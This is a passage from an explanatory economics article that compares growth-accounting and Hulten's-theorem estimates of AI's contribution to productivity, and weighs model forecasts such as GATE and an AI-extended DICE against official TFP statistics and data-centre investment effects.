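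The theorem also assumes an efficient economy. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large firms dominate data and computing power and can keep out competitors. When prices exceed costs, moving inputs between activities can itself raise or lower output, and this effect can be as large as the direct saving.

### Growth accounting for AI

Growth accountants begin with the AI that firms use and not with the tasks it might do:

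contribution to output growth = (AI's income share) × (growth of AI input)

The Cleveland Fed model uses computers as a proxy for AI and gives them 1.3 per cent of income. If AI input grows by 50 per cent in a year, it adds 0.013 × 50, or 0.65 percentage points, to output growth. That is ten times Acemoglu's annual figure, even though the income share is very small.

The simple product is somewhat too high, because each extra unit of AI adds less output than the one before. Statisticians correct for this by using logarithms and averaging the share over the two years. If the share stays at 1.3 per cent, the contribution is 0.53 percentage points.

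These contributions also do not subtract the cost of the AI. If firms get 50 per cent more AI because its price has fallen by a third, their spending is unchanged and the whole contribution is a gain. If the price has not changed and firms buy 50 per cent more, they spend 0.65 more and produce 0.65 more, so the economy is no better off. The gain comes from cheaper AI, and growth accounting and Hulten's theorem agree on its size. In logarithms, a fall of a third in price is the same size as a rise of a half in quantity, so multiplying AI's share by the logarithmic fall in its price also gives 0.53.

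The share is easy to get wrong. If a third of the AI is rented, the share that AI-using firms report drops to 0.87 per cent and the simple product to 0.43 points. But most computers do not run AI. Worldwide revenue from AI software and services was below 0.1 per cent of output in 2025, so 50 per cent growth contributes less than 0.05 points. Even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents, measured in logarithms, would contribute at most about 0.15 points.

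The choice of price index matters just as much. Suppose spending rises by 10 per cent and the share is 1.3 per cent throughout.

| Assumed fall in AI's price | Growth of AI input | Contribution, simple product | Contribution, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 24.5% (tokens from leading models) | 46% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 27% (chips of constant quality) | 51% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
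| 38.5% (tokens adjusted for capability) | 79% | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 92% (cheapest model reaching a fixed score) | 1,275% | 17 | 3.4 |

The prediction in the last row is implausible for a country whose output grew by 2.6 per cent. Either the income share of this kind of AI is far below 1.3 per cent or benchmark scores are a poor measure of useful work, and probably both are true.

Bontadini and colleagues' 2025 paper adds a second term for countries that make AI as well as use it. The "use effect" is the income share times the growth of capital per hour. The "production effect" is productivity growth in making software and other knowledge, times the size of that sector. They expect the two together to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth and about 0.3 in Europe. The effects are this large partly because software production and delivery already make up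 about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies, a share that British steam engines took about a century to reach. The forecast depends on how much faster AI improves than the average technology, for which they try a range of assumed values.

### When accumulation and automation interact

Both methods treat the amount of AI and the range of its tasks as separate. In the earlier example of people and AI sharing tasks, more AI and a wider range of tasks together raised output by about three times as much as the two changes did separately. With 100 units of AI in use, the wider range also raised the return on one more unit from 0.09 to 0.59.

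GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, builds on this interaction. It links the compute used to develop AI, adjusted for better algorithms, to the share of tasks AI can do. Automation raises the return on compute, so investors build more. Some of the new compute trains more capable models, which automate further tasks, and some runs existing models. Research lowers the cost of hardware and software, while adjustment costs limit how fast investment can rise. With its default settings, GATE predicts growth that no large economy has sustained. Epoch AI lets users change the parameters in an interactive version, which is sensible because the link from compute to tasks matters most and nobody has measured it outside a few kinds of work.

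The simulation by Jones and Tonetti has a similar loop. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI capital to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. AI capital raises both TFP growth and capital's share of income. Growth per head settles near 2.1 per cent a year on one path and reaches 4.1 per cent by 2100 on the other, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. These rates follow from assumptions, because Ye and colleagues set the first path to resemble earlier computing technology and the second to resemble the Industrial Revolution. They then study the consequences for the climate. The model does, however, predict that on the faster path AI at first attracts so much investment that the capital stock in the rest of the economy shrinks.

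### The official statistics

None of this acceleration is visible yet. According to Bontadini and colleagues, American TFP grew by 0.4 per cent a year in 2012–17 and 0.9 per cent in 2017–24. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 0.8 per cent in 2025, for a slightly narrower part of the economy. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) notes that gains are clear in studies of single tasks but hard to find in official figures.

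The Bureau publishes those growth figures to one decimal place, which is too coarse to distinguish the modest forecasts from zero. Arnon's 0.01 points for 2025 or Acemoglu's 0.06 would be lost in rounding, as would much of the 0.1 points a year that the US Congressional Budget Office expects from AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. The highest forecasts are easier to test. In 2025 output grew 1.5 points faster than labour input, so AI could have contributed 1.8 points only if everything else combined had subtracted 0.3. But Anthropic's range is an average over future years, so a slow start would not refute it.

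Bontadini and colleagues think that AI has already affected productivity growth. They find that making and using software accounted for half of the 2.0 per cent annual growth in American labour productivity in 2017–24, and for half of its 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17. But most of those years came before ChatGPT, and the software includes payroll systems and web shops, so how much of this contribution came from AI remains a guess.

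Spending on data centres has a separate effect on output, which is larger in the short run. Lawder (2026) reports for Reuters, in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, that the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, with strong AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. GDP counts a data centre as output when a firm builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose an economy with output of 100 raises its data centre spending from 1 to 2 and imports 0.6 of the extra in the form of chips. GDP rises by at most 0.4 that year, and by less if the builders would have been building something else. If spending stays at 2 the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

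Output made with the data centre comes later. If the extra 1 of capital earns 10 per cent after wear and loses 30 per cent of its value a year, it adds 0.4 to annual output. GDP includes the full 0.4, although 0.3 of it goes on replacing worn-out chips. A country can therefore have fast AI-led growth for a few years with little lasting gain, and the early GDP figures will look much the same whether or not the gain lasts.

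### What the forecasts take as given

Every forecast based on Hulten's theorem fixes AI's abilities in advance. The ceiling of 2 points a year reflects what raters in 2023 thought AI could do, and it rises with each task added to the exposed list. The predicted gain is always positive because the formula counts only tasks where AI saves money, but firms also adopt tools that lose money at first. Acemoglu cites work on digital technology in which the flat part of the productivity curve lasts at least 20 years. Aghion and Bunel note that factories took about 30 years to get much out of electricity, because they first had to stop arranging their machines around a central shaft. Bontadini and colleagues' 2026 draft gives AI-using firms a separate stock of organisational capital for this reason, but nobody measures that stock directly.

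Forecasters take adoption curves for AI from earlier technologies, and they have no rule for choosing which technology to use. If AI spreads like mobile phones rather than electricity, the OECD's adoption figure for the United States doubles, and a forecast that multiplies by that figure nearly doubles too.

Most of the calculations leave out new products, new kinds of work and research. Aghion and Bunel exclude AI's effect on the production of ideas, and Arnon says the Penn Wharton projections exclude innovation, product quality and new tasks. These omissions probably make the forecasts too low, though Acemoglu points out that some new uses of AI will bring in revenue while doing harm. In an experiment with college students, users would pay an average of $53 a month to keep TikTok or Instagram, and $19 a month to have everyone they know leave. Acemoglu takes this to mean that each $53 of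 revenue from such products, which GDP would include, comes with a net loss to their users of $19.

The productivity forecasts also leave out climate damage. In Ye and colleagues' model, under today's weak climate policies, the warming that AI causes cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains on the slower path and a quarter on the faster one.
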